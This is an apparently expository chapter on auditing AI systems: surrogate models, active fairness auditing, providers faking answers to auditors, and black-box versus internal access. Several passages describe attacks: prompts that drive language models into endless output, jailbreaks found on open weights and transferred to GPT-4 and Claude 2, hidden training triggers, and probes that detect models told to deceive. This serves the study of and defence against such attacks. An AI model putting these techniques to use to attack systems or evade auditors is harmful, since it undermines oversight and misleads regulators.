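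The script had an even greater advantage, because the people who wrote it knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. An early version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, so they improved it before the real test. Its perfect score shows that an auditor who knows what to look for may not need a language model. The comparison would be fairer if one team planted the flaws and another team, which had not been told what kinds they were, wrote both the script and the prompt.

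## Using a surrogate in place of a language model

Astra could request predictions for thousands of invented patients because the stroke models were small and ran locally. Replies from a commercial language model are slower and cost money, so an auditor may want a small surrogate to predict some of them instead. Whether the surrogate is good enough depends on the auditor's question, because one that predicts single replies well can still be wrong about a gap between groups or about what happens when many agents interact.

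### Bounding the gap with two surrogates

*Audit Me If You Can* tests a method for measuring gaps between two groups with few queries. Here the gap is in ranking quality instead of approval rates, and it is calculated as the difference in the area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis scores. For a hate-speech detector, the area under the curve shows how reliably toxic comments get higher scores than harmless ones. The auditor already has human labels for which comments are toxic, so she needs queries only for the scores.

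She fits two surrogates to the same replies, requiring both to match every score she has seen to within 0.01. She trains one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. She then queries the 16 comments on which their scores differ most, refits both surrogates and repeats. Her estimate is the midpoint between the two gaps.

Suppose that after 100 queries the surrogates have gaps of 0.20 and 0.08. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.14, which could be wrong by 0.06. If one surrogate scores a comment at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, the comment is worth querying because the reply will contradict at least one of them. The idea comes from Yan and Zhang's active fairness auditing, but the surrogates here are copies of BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, instead of linear rules.

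The researchers audited two models, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts. One was a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately made flawed by flipping many of its training labels, more often for comments about Black people, which produced a gap of about 0.14. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which scored how likely it was that the subject of a short biography was a professor. Its gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target. Each random sample had the same proportion of each group as the pool.

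| Audited model | Target error | Random sample, no surrogate | Two surrogates, random queries | Two surrogates, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the stricter target, using the surrogates accounted for most of the saving in queries, and choosing which queries to send reduced the number further. The last row means little, because an auditor who reported a gap of zero without sending any queries would also have been within 0.05. Early in the audit of GPT-4.1-mini, the surrogates increased the error. After 100 queries, the average error was 0.098 with them, more than twice the true gap, and 0.058 with the random sample.

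If the audited model were one of the candidates, the true gap would always lie between the two surrogates' gaps. The hate-speech detector was a version of BERT, and its true gap lay in this interval at least 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, which BERT can't fully imitate, the true gap lay in the interval only 33% to 37% of the time. The misses averaged only about 0.01, but an auditor can't present such an interval as a margin of error. *Audit Me If You Can* recommends treating it only as a rough guide when the surrogate and the audited model differ in design.

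The method also needs a lot of computing. Refitting the surrogates and choosing the inputs took 17 to 40 seconds on a graphics processor for every query sent. If replies are cheap and the provider doesn't limit queries, querying a random sample of inputs may cost less overall.

### Scores match before the gap does

The same researchers also tried simply copying the hate-speech detector with one fine-tuned BERT model, the surrogate mentioned earlier that needed some 500 to 750 queries to reproduce the gap reliably. After only a few hundred queries, its scores and rankings were close to the detector's, but it often favoured the same group as the detector by a different amount.

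As with approval rates, errors in the two groups can add up. If the copy's area were 0.03 too low for the group that the detector ranks better and 0.03 too high for the other, the gap of 0.14 would shrink to 0.08.

The method with two surrogates would have finished long before the copy became reliable. The detector was also easy to copy because the copy had the same basic design. An auditor may need more than 750 queries to copy a large commercial model.

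### Reaching rare behaviour in stages

An auditor who wants to know how often a model does something rare will find no examples in most of her queries. Eshra and colleagues studied prompts that make language models waste money and computing time by writing at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or repeating themselves almost endlessly.

The small language model takes the place of the users and supplies the prompts. It is not a surrogate in the sense used so far, because it is never fitted to the audited model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The method draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the small model's space and replaces each point with the nearest token. The result is a string of 40 tokens that need not make sense. Changing the random numbers slightly gives a similar prompt, so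 the auditor can try prompts close to any that produced a long reply.

The sampling then proceeds in stages. For the model Qwen3-14B it went as follows:

1. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies, which all had at least 330 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brought the reply below 330 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. A tenth of these got replies of at least 562 tokens.
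3. They repeated the process from that tenth, and 39.4% of the new set reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimated probability of such a reply to a random prompt is the product of the three shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.0039

This took 2,800 queries, because each later stage reuses 100 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced about 11 cases, enough for a rough estimate. Stages help more when the behaviour is rarer. Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 queries to estimate a rate of 0.034% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. That many random prompts would have produced about one case.

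To check the method, they ran it five times on each of four set-ups where plain sampling was also practical. The averages all fell within the 95% intervals from plain sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events, where they had nothing to compare it with.

### Two small models, two failure rates

Eshra and colleagues repeated the estimates for two recent models with prompts from two different small models:

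| Audited model | Behaviour | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Over-long reply | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetitive reply | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Over-long reply | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Repetitive reply | 5.7% | 0.6% |

The estimates of how often Qwen3.8-27B repeats itself differ by a factor of 56, far too much to be due to chance. The two small models place tokens differently in embedding space, so the same random numbers produce different prompts, and Qwen3.8-27B repeats itself far more often on one set than on the other. Each estimate is the failure rate for its own set of prompts, just as the lender's parity gap depends on who applies.

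The two figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated rate of over-long replies ranged from 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The figures don't estimate how often the failure happens to real users, who seldom type random tokens. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts.

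### Replacing agents in a simulation

Simulations of many interacting agents need even more replies, because every agent makes a new decision at every step. A surrogate can produce these decisions with very little compute. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a model with 13 million parameters that replaced a language model in a simulated stock market and made 200,000 decisions in 12 minutes. It produced somewhat fewer extreme days than the language model, which already produced fewer than the real market.

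Errors in such a simulation can build up, because each decision changes what the other agents see next. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a surrogate with this problem in mind. They placed 17 agents on a circle. For each agent at each step, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini received a description of the other agents' relative positions and chose whether the agent should move forward, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps therefore took 1,700 calls.

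The description was either a six-number summary or one of two histograms, which listed how many of the other agents were in each of 24 sections of the circle. With the summary, the agents gathered in one place whenever moving forward had its normal effect, but with the histograms they never fully gathered. The researchers fitted a separate surrogate for each description to predict the probability of each of the three moves.

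They asked separate questions about each surrogate:

- Can it predict the moves for artificial arrangements of agents that were left out of its training data?
- Does its training data cover the arrangements that real runs produce?
- If it controls the agents in a new run, does the run turn out as it would with the language model?

All three surrogates passed the test on left-out arrangements, but both histogram surrogates failed the coverage check. Among arrangements like those in real runs, none of 36 had adequate coverage for one histogram, and only 5% of 1,430 did for the other. In most of the arrangements without adequate coverage, GPT had responded inconsistently to arrangements that the surrogate represented as alike. The researchers dropped both histogram surrogates before paying for new runs.

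### One error and its repair

The surrogate for the six-number summary had adequate coverage, but it sometimes predicted that an agent would stay where GPT always moved. GPT mostly stayed when the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, but moved if one group was even 2% larger. The surrogate learned to stay in the balanced case, but it also gave staying an average probability of 13% on 30 arrangements from real runs in which GPT never stayed. In a group of 17, about two agents would wrongly stand still at each step, and the others would respond to their positions.

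To fix this, Ezaki and colleagues split the surrogate in two. One part handles almost perfectly balanced arrangements, and the other handles the rest, relying on fewer, more similar examples. For the 30 arrangements, the average probability of staying fell to 3%.

They then froze the new version and compared it with 44 new runs controlled by GPT, which took 55,600 calls. These runs used new step sizes and either 9 or 17 agents, and in some of them the agents moved in the opposite direction to the one GPT chose. The repair reduced the error in the share of agents moving by an average of 5.7 percentage points compared with the old version. It barely improved the most important prediction, which was whether the agents would gather. The error in how closely they had gathered by the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.013, and in some conditions the new version did worse.

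*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) includes this kind of test in its method. It fits surrogates only to individual decisions, never to the whole group's outcome, so every prediction of a group outcome tests the surrogates on new data.

A physics study suggests that single-step accuracy can be a poor guide even for choosing a surrogate. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) compared 14 networks by how many steps a simulation ran with each before failing. The network with the largest single-step error typically lasted 75 steps, while the one with the smallest lasted 21. Two versions of the same network, trained on the same data with the same settings, lasted 56 and 397 steps.

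### Searching for the worst case

An auditor can query a surrogate millions of times, so it is tempting to use one to search for the most extreme case. Suppose the lender's auditor wants to find the applicant whose postcode costs them most. In truth, moving to a particular postcode lowers every applicant's score by 0.2 in log-odds. Her surrogate's estimates of this drop are correct on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The more applicants she searches, the larger the biggest predicted drop becomes:

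| Applicants searched | Typical largest predicted drop | True drop for that applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The whole increase is error, because when she picks the largest prediction, she picks the applicant for whom the surrogate most overestimates the drop. If the true drops varied, she would also be more likely to pick someone with a large true drop, but the prediction for that person would still tend to be too high.

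Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this excess the selection tax. If the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then for a search of *N* candidates

average excess ≤ 2σ√(ln *N*)

A surrogate with high fidelity can still rank one of the worst candidates highest. Suppose the true value is 1 for 500 candidates and 0 for another 500, and the surrogate is exactly right about 999 of them but gives one of the zeros a value of 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, but the candidate it ranks highest has a true value of 0.

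### Checking the cases the search selects

A check on random cases can easily miss this. Suppose the surrogate greatly exaggerates the effect of postcode for 1% of applicants. In a random sample of 100, the auditor would find about one such error and might reasonably trust the surrogate. But if she takes the highest prediction from each batch of 100 applicants, the chance that a batch contains at least one exaggerated case is

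1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

If the exaggerated predictions are higher than all the others, 63% of the cases she selects will be wrong.

Ma and Zhao recommend checking the search itself. The auditor draws a new batch of 100 applicants, finds the one with the highest prediction, queries the real model about that applicant only, and repeats. By the 3/ε rule, if none of 300 selected cases has an exaggerated prediction, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of selected cases do. To get the same assurance from random cases, she would have to show that at most about one applicant in 10,000 has an exaggerated prediction, which takes about 30,000 queries.

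Ma and Zhao tested this on engineering problems, such as choosing the settings for a machine-learning model, where they knew every candidate's true value, but not on language models. In one comparison, two surrogates built by the same recipe each overestimated about 25% of random candidates by more than the permitted amount. When they used each surrogate to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, one never overestimated its choice and the other always did. Testing on random candidates did not reveal this difference, and it greatly overstated the first surrogate's risk of overestimating its choice. An auditor who refits her surrogate should therefore repeat the check, even if nothing else has changed.

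The auditor must also keep the surrogate's predictions separate from the real replies. Ma and Zhao give an example with two candidates in which a procedure counts predictions as measurements. It reaches high confidence in the wrong candidate without making any real measurements, because the surrogate's predictions are consistent with one another.

A violation that the real model confirms is valid even if the surrogate is inaccurate, but it is harder to tell whether the search missed a worse one. Ma and Zhao test for this by comparing each selected candidate with a new random one and counting how often the random one is better. An auditor looking for harm would instead count how often it is worse. Across 432 surrogates, 120 of these comparisons predicted the loss in value from each surrogate's choices much better than R² did. The rank correlations were 0.80 to 0.94 for the comparisons and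 as low as 0.33 for R².

A guarantee requires far more real evaluations. In a simulated search of 100 candidates at a time, it took about 250 real evaluations to certify a minimum value for the selected candidates, and at least 5,990 to certify that the search would miss a clearly better candidate at most 10% of the time.

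## When the audited party shapes the evidence

Checking a surrogate against the real system's replies helps only if the system answers auditors the same way it answers everyone else. A provider that risks a fine has a reason to make the system answer auditors differently. It often has the opportunity too, because regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025).

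*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators search for fraudulent advertisements by keyword. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam advertisements than they would have found with other keywords. Other distortions in the evidence may be accidental, such as the errors that researchers found in data Meta gave them for the Social Science One project.

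### Explanations that look fairer than the system

A provider can offer its own surrogate as an explanation of its system. In the earlier example, a surrogate agreed with the lender's model on 98.5% of applicants but had no parity gap, while the model had a gap of 15 points. The auditor had fitted that surrogate by accident, but a lender could look for one on purpose. Many simple models may match a system about equally well and have different gaps, so a provider can present the one that looks fairest and still report its fidelity truthfully.

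Yan and Zhang's bound implies that an explanation hiding the lender's whole gap must disagree with the model on at least 1.5% of applicants. The minimum would be 7.5% if the two groups were equally large. A short list of rules can't limit its disagreements this precisely, so the real loss of fidelity is larger, and measuring how much larger requires experiments.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, trained one model to predict high incomes from census data and another to predict reoffending from ProPublica's COMPAS file. They then searched for short rule lists with at most half the model's parity gap. On the income data, the best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points, compared with the model's 13. On the reoffending data, the best list had a gap of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people,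 which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

It was easier to make explanations of single decisions look fair. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and for whom it showed a gap of more than 5 points among similar people. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model and had no gap among those similar people. A woman who received such an explanation could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

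A larger study, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, covered four data sets, four kinds of audited model and four measures of unfairness. Logistic regressions with at most half the model's unfairness kept the following fidelity:

| Data | Parity gap of the audited models (points) | Fidelity of the fairer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 16–17 | above 92% |
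| Bank marketing | 9–10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | 24–28 | above 81% |
| Credit-card default | 2–3 | above 90% |

The last row is weak evidence, because halving a gap of 3 points hides very little. In the other rows, the explanations hide a large gap and lose little fidelity compared with ones fitted without a fairness requirement.

Most misleading explanations would pass a test on people the provider did not have in mind. The 2019 study had found slightly lower fidelity on new people, which suggested that such a test might work, but in 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues found similar fidelity and similar unfairness. Many explanations also had high fidelity to other models. One matched a neural network on 95% of people in the income data and three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. This is not very surprising, since models trained for the same task tend to agree about most people.

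The same study suggests that auditors could use surrogates better by computing the smallest and largest gap among all explanations of a given type and fidelity, instead of asking whether one explanation is faithful. This range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS. When it is wide, an auditor can infer almost nothing about the gap in the system from the gap in the provider's explanation.

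It is simpler for the auditor to ignore the explanation and count the system's own decisions. A misleading explanation can't change a gap in outcomes that she computes from those decisions. It is more dangerous when she wants to know which inputs the system uses, but she can then test the explanation with pairs of queries.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

Counting decisions fails if the provider changes the answers it gives during the audit. A few changes can be enough. Godinot and colleagues show that

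changed answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × number of queries from the smaller group

If the auditor sends 200 queries from each group, the audited party can change two answers to reduce the measured gap by one percentage point. Suppose the lender's true gap is 15 points and the permitted gap is 10. With 250 queries from each group, the lender could turn a failure into a pass by changing 13 of the 500 answers.

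More queries through the same channel would not reveal this. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues give a short proof in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. Any set of answers that meets the standard could have come from an honest provider with a fairer system, so the answers alone cannot show that the provider is lying.

### Manipulation-proof auditing

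Yan and Zhang's active auditing, described earlier, deals with a milder threat. The provider answers truthfully for the model it shows the auditor, but may later replace that model. The replacement must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, because she can repeat them at any time.

The auditor assumes that both models belong to some class *H*, such as linear rules. Let *S* be the set of inputs she has queried, and let the gap be group A's approval rate minus group B's, so that it can be negative. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if

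| gap of *g* − gap of *g*′ | < ε for all *g* and *g*′ in *H* that match every answer on *S*

The auditor's estimate must also be within ε of the gap of the model that answered the queries. These two conditions keep the estimate close to the gap of every model in the class that the answers have not ruled out.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that this is sometimes out of reach. If the class can fit any pattern of approvals and refusals, then

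range of possible gaps = 2 − share of group A queried − share of group B queried

Suppose the auditor queries 250 people in each of the lender's groups and sees 150 approvals in A and 112 in B. A replacement could approve everyone else in A and refuse everyone else in B, which gives approval rates of 98.9% and 11.2% and a gap of 88 points. It could also do the reverse, for a gap of −85 points. The possible gaps span about 172 points, which matches the formula's result of 2 − 0.028 − 0.25 = 1.72.

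The formula contains only the number of people queried in each group. It doesn't matter which people they were or what the model answered, because in such a class an answer about one applicant reveals nothing about any other. Choosing queries cleverly is therefore no better than choosing the same number from each group at random. To reduce the range to 10 points, the auditor would have to query all of group B and 90% of group A, or 9,100 people. An auditor who doesn't know the class is in the same position, since she can't rule anything out.

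Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how much a replacement could widen the gap even if the auditor had somehow picked the best possible queries. Let *N* be the number of people refused in the favoured group plus the number approved in the other, since these are the decisions that a provider could reverse to widen the gap. With *B* queries,

possible increase in the gap ≥ (*N* − *B*) / size of the larger group

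The lender refuses 3,600 people in group A and approves 450 in group B, so *N* is 4,050. After 500 perfectly chosen queries, a replacement could still widen the gap from 15 points to 54, an increase of 3,550/9,000, or 39 points.

### Flexible models are harder to pin down

Few real models can fit every possible pattern, so how close they come matters in practice. Godinot and colleagues begin with an artificial class of models that store approvals for at most *m* people and refuse everyone else. If the lender's model could store only 100 approvals, the auditor would know before sending any queries that its gap could not exceed 1.1 points in favour of group A or 10 points in favour of group B. Each approval she then found would use up one of the 100 places. With room for 5,000 approvals, the possible gaps would span 156 points. In simulations, the advantage of the best queries over random ones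 shrank as *m* grew.

The researchers then tested linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees with 500 settings. They measured each one's capacity by replacing the real labels with coin tosses and seeing how well the best model of that type could fit them. A capacity of 0 means the fit is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect fit to any labels. They measured manipulability as the average range of gaps still possible after querying a random 10% of the data.

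Manipulability rose with capacity on all three data sets. On the census income data and a small set of student records, the most flexible trees came close to the maximum capacity and manipulability. On COMPAS, no model had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker.

On the two larger data sets, the settings that predicted best had low capacity and left almost no room for manipulation, so a provider that chooses its model honestly may be easy to audit. But a provider that wanted room to manipulate could choose the most manipulable settings instead of the most accurate ones. Doing so lowered accuracy by less than 1%, except for trees and linear models on the student records.

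Verma and colleagues also found much less room for manipulation in practice than in their worst case. With logistic regression on COMPAS data, a replacement model could hardly change the gap after about 50 audit queries. A regulator could use this by requiring a simple type of model, which would also satisfy Rudin, but the regulator would still need to verify that the provider used that type after the audit.

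### Private data with known answers

If the provider may also lie during the audit, the auditor needs evidence from elsewhere. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider an auditor who has her own labelled data, cases whose correct answers she already knows. An honest provider's model should get most of them right. Answers that a provider has altered to look fair tend to contain more errors, so the auditor checks both the fairness gap and the error rate.

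Another lender's records, for example, might show which of 500 applicants repaid their loans. Suppose good models get about 16% of such cases wrong, and the auditor accepts up to 20%, or 100 errors. The audited lender's real answers contain 80 errors. It would have to change at least 38 answers to hide the whole gap of 15 points. If each change turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the total would be 118 errors, and the auditor would notice. But hiding 5 points takes only 13 changes, which would bring the total to at most 93 errors, and the auditor would accept that.

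The auditor's data must be private, because a provider that knows what the auditor will accept can choose answers that are both fair and plausible, if any exist. Even private data don't help if the correct answers have no fairness gap, because then making the provider's answers fairer need not make them less plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, in a model where all plausible sets of answers are equally likely, the chance of detection in this case is zero.

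In the experiments, models predicted employment from US census data or judged photographs of celebrities. Before the auditor applied any limit on errors, a provider could alter its answers to hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, which was nearly all of the original unfairness in most cases. With a limit and up to 5,000 queries, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero for the model that judged whether somebody was smiling. For another photograph attribute and for both employment models, some of the gap stayed hidden however many queries the auditor sent.

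Smiling is easy to judge, so an honest provider's model makes few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. Loan repayment and reoffending are much harder to predict, so she has to tolerate many errors. The experiments set the limit at the error rate of the best model the researchers could train. In a real audit, a limit that strict could lead the auditor to accuse an honest provider whose model was only mediocre.

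### Comparing two sources

Records of ordinary use are more direct evidence, because they show what the provider told its customers. Suppose the auditor has *k* such answers and mixes those cases into her queries at random. If the provider changes a share *s* of all its answers without recognising those cases, she will catch at least one changed answer with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For the lender that changes 13 of 500 answers, *s* is 2.6%, so she would catch a change 41% of the time with 20 known answers and 73% of the time with 50.

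This assumes that an honest provider's two sources always agree. In practice, a clerk may have mistyped a form or the records may lack a field. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore allow for a rate *q* of innocent mismatches. If the provider changes a share γ of the answers that the auditor checks,

mismatch rate = γ(1 − *q*) + (1 − γ)*q*

The auditor reports manipulation when she finds more mismatches than *q* alone could plausibly explain.

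Suppose the lender must keep the gap between its approval rates for groups A and B below 6 points. Its model approves 60% of group A and 55% of group B through a special audit interface, so it passes. But a consumer organization has collected refusal letters that the lender sent in the same months. The auditor submits the applications of 100 refused people from each group to the audit interface. She expects its decision to differ from the letter for innocent reasons in 2% of cases.

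| | Refused in ordinary use | Approved by the audit interface |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 2 |
| Group B | 100 | 19 |

If the lender were honest, the chance of six or more mismatches in a group of 100 would be only about 1.5%, so 19 is strong evidence that the two sources describe different behaviour. The auditor can also solve the formula for γ, which suggests that the interface turned about 18% of group B's refusals into approvals. The interface still refuses 45% of the group, so the real refusal rate is about 0.45/0.82, or 55%, and the real approval rate is about 45%. This estimate is rough because it uses only 100 letters, and the real approval rate could be between about 39% and 50%. Even 50% would put the gap at 10 points, well over the limit.

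The lender might reply that it changed its model between the letters and the audit, so the dates have to match. The auditor also needs a source other than the lender for the 2%. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that supplies this figure can inflate it enough to make its own manipulation look like ordinary noise.

They tested the method on a simulated income predictor with an impact ratio of 0.24 between women and men. The audit interface could raise the ratio to the required 0.8 by changing about 32% of the unfavourable answers for women. The auditor had to infer sex from French first names to compare the two sources, which she could do with 94.2% accuracy. The reported chance of detection was 70% with 127 comparisons and 100% with about 340, out of 750 queries in total. The 70% is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives almost 100% for these numbers. Each comparison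 also takes a query that the auditor could have used to estimate the impact ratio.

An auditor can use the public website or app as a second source. Researchers found differences between TikTok's research interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The comparison works only if the provider doesn't recognise the auditor posing as an ordinary user.

### Hiding which answers matter

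Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider commit to its answers before it knows which ones the auditor will read. A lender, for example, would run its model on 2,000 applicants and store the results. The auditor would then retrieve 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides her choices from the lender. In tests, each retrieval from a 128-megabyte database took less than 30 milliseconds.

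This often roughly doubled the calculated chance of catching a provider with known answers, compared with an ordinary audit of the same size. It helped little when one group was very small. In a data set of social-media posts where the smaller group made up 8%, the chance remained very low even with 50 known answers.

The doubling also depends on how cautious the provider is. Because the auditor reads a random sample, the provider has to change about the same share of answers as before, plus a safety margin in case of an unfavorable sample. The calculations assume the provider wants an 80% chance of passing. A provider content with an even chance could drop the margin, and hiding the queries would hardly make that provider easier to catch.

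Other proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These proofs give stronger guarantees but need the provider's cooperation and often a lot of computation.

### What stays hidden

Small changes can pass as noise. If the lender's interface turned only 2% of group B's refusals into approvals, the auditor would expect four mismatches in 100 instead of two and would usually suspect nothing. The lender could hide about 1 point of its gap this way. Checking more letters would help the auditor detect the change, but only if she knows whether innocent mismatches occur 2% or 4% of the time.

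A comparison also covers only the kinds of people who appear in both sources. If the consumer group has no letters from self-employed applicants, the lender could treat them differently without creating a mismatch. Records that the provider selects are even weaker evidence. Aïvodji and colleagues cite earlier research on providers that present a biased sample of their own data as evidence of fairness.

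A provider may not need to falsify evidence if the test is too narrow. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) describes platforms that improve a published safety score by switching between versions of content with the same meaning, without reducing the harm. The paper proposes a score that treats such versions alike, but notes that this doesn't stop platforms from lobbying over the audit's rules.

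All these defences also assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the platform and submits false results to a joint audit. Its method compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's past reports, so it doesn't penalise honest auditors just because their results differ from everyone else's.

Finally, mismatches show that two sources disagree, but not why. A faulty interface and a dishonest provider can produce the same mismatches. To tell them apart, an investigator would need access to the provider's code, logs or staff, or perhaps to the model's internal activity.

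## How much more an auditor learns by seeing inside

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor loses without access to a system's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the auditor loses a great deal. Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and find practical advantages in it.

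### The case for each

An AI system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so an auditor limited to queries has to guess which ones are worth sending. Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses often miss faults that ordinary tests also miss, such as a hidden trigger planted during training. The auditor also can't test the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter in front of it.

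An auditor who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. Following the gradient usually leads to a harmful input much faster than trial and error. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

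Outsiders can get some of these benefits from a different model. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the weights of an open model to develop an attack, then trying it on the closed models. Nobody had fitted the open model to the closed models' replies, but it was similar enough that attacks found with it were worth trying on them.

Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can help show that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence against such pandering. But auditors will rarely get this result, because a model that can follow a conversation normally retains information about what the user has said.

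Cen and Alur argue for auditing by query mostly on practical grounds. Queries don't expose trade secrets or training data, and the same test works across vendors' products, even after a vendor redesigns its model. They also write that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters could hide their preferences from an auditor. That claim is too strong because audits of these systems can also be manipulated.

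They accept that queries can miss things such as the developer's intentions, which matter in much of US law. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 had an objective that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with queries might have noticed that the feed favoured angry posts, but one with access to the training procedure could have read the weight directly.

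The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because a level of access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. But Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit has to be more thorough. Neither paper measures how much better an auditor does with more access.

### Measuring the value of access

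Goyal and colleagues measured this for three tasks. For each, they trained a neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (their measure of the auditor's computing capacity) and how much of the audited model's working the probe was given. A neural network calculates its output in layers, each a list of numbers computed from the layer before. The probe first received only the decision, then also the raw score, and then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output.

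The first task was to estimate parity gaps in small classifiers with five inputs, using between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Access to scores and hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's decisions, and those were already available to the probe.

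The benefit of a larger probe comes partly from the design. With 100 queries, the probe received 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had to pass them all through a single unit. They also had to learn from examples how to compute a gap from these numbers, whereas the lender's auditor can compute it directly by subtracting one approval rate from another.

### Swapped answers

In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender would be doing the same if it answered an auditor's query about a refused applicant with the output for a similar, approved applicant. The probe had to distinguish the swapped responses from the genuine ones.

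Goyal and colleagues report the result as an AUROC, the area under the curve also used in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

With decisions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. An approval looks the same for every applicant, so the probe could not have detected a wrong one without information about the model. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first 0.05. The first layer is computed directly from the applicant's details, so it probably retains traces of the wrong applicant that later layers have lost.

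The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the substitute was about as far from the cut-off as the real applicant. When Goyal and colleagues instead used the nearest applicant with the opposite decision, the substitutes' scores were unusually close to the cut-off, and an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the score alone.

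A real auditor would have a harder time for two reasons. The researchers trained the probes on about 1,050 similar models in which they knew every swap, and nobody has such a collection for commercial lenders. The simulated developer also handed over genuine internal values for the substitute, while a real developer might invent them, although faking several consistent layers is harder than faking one decision. However, an auditor with a second source, such as refusal letters, can catch changed decisions without seeing inside the model.

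### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

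| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
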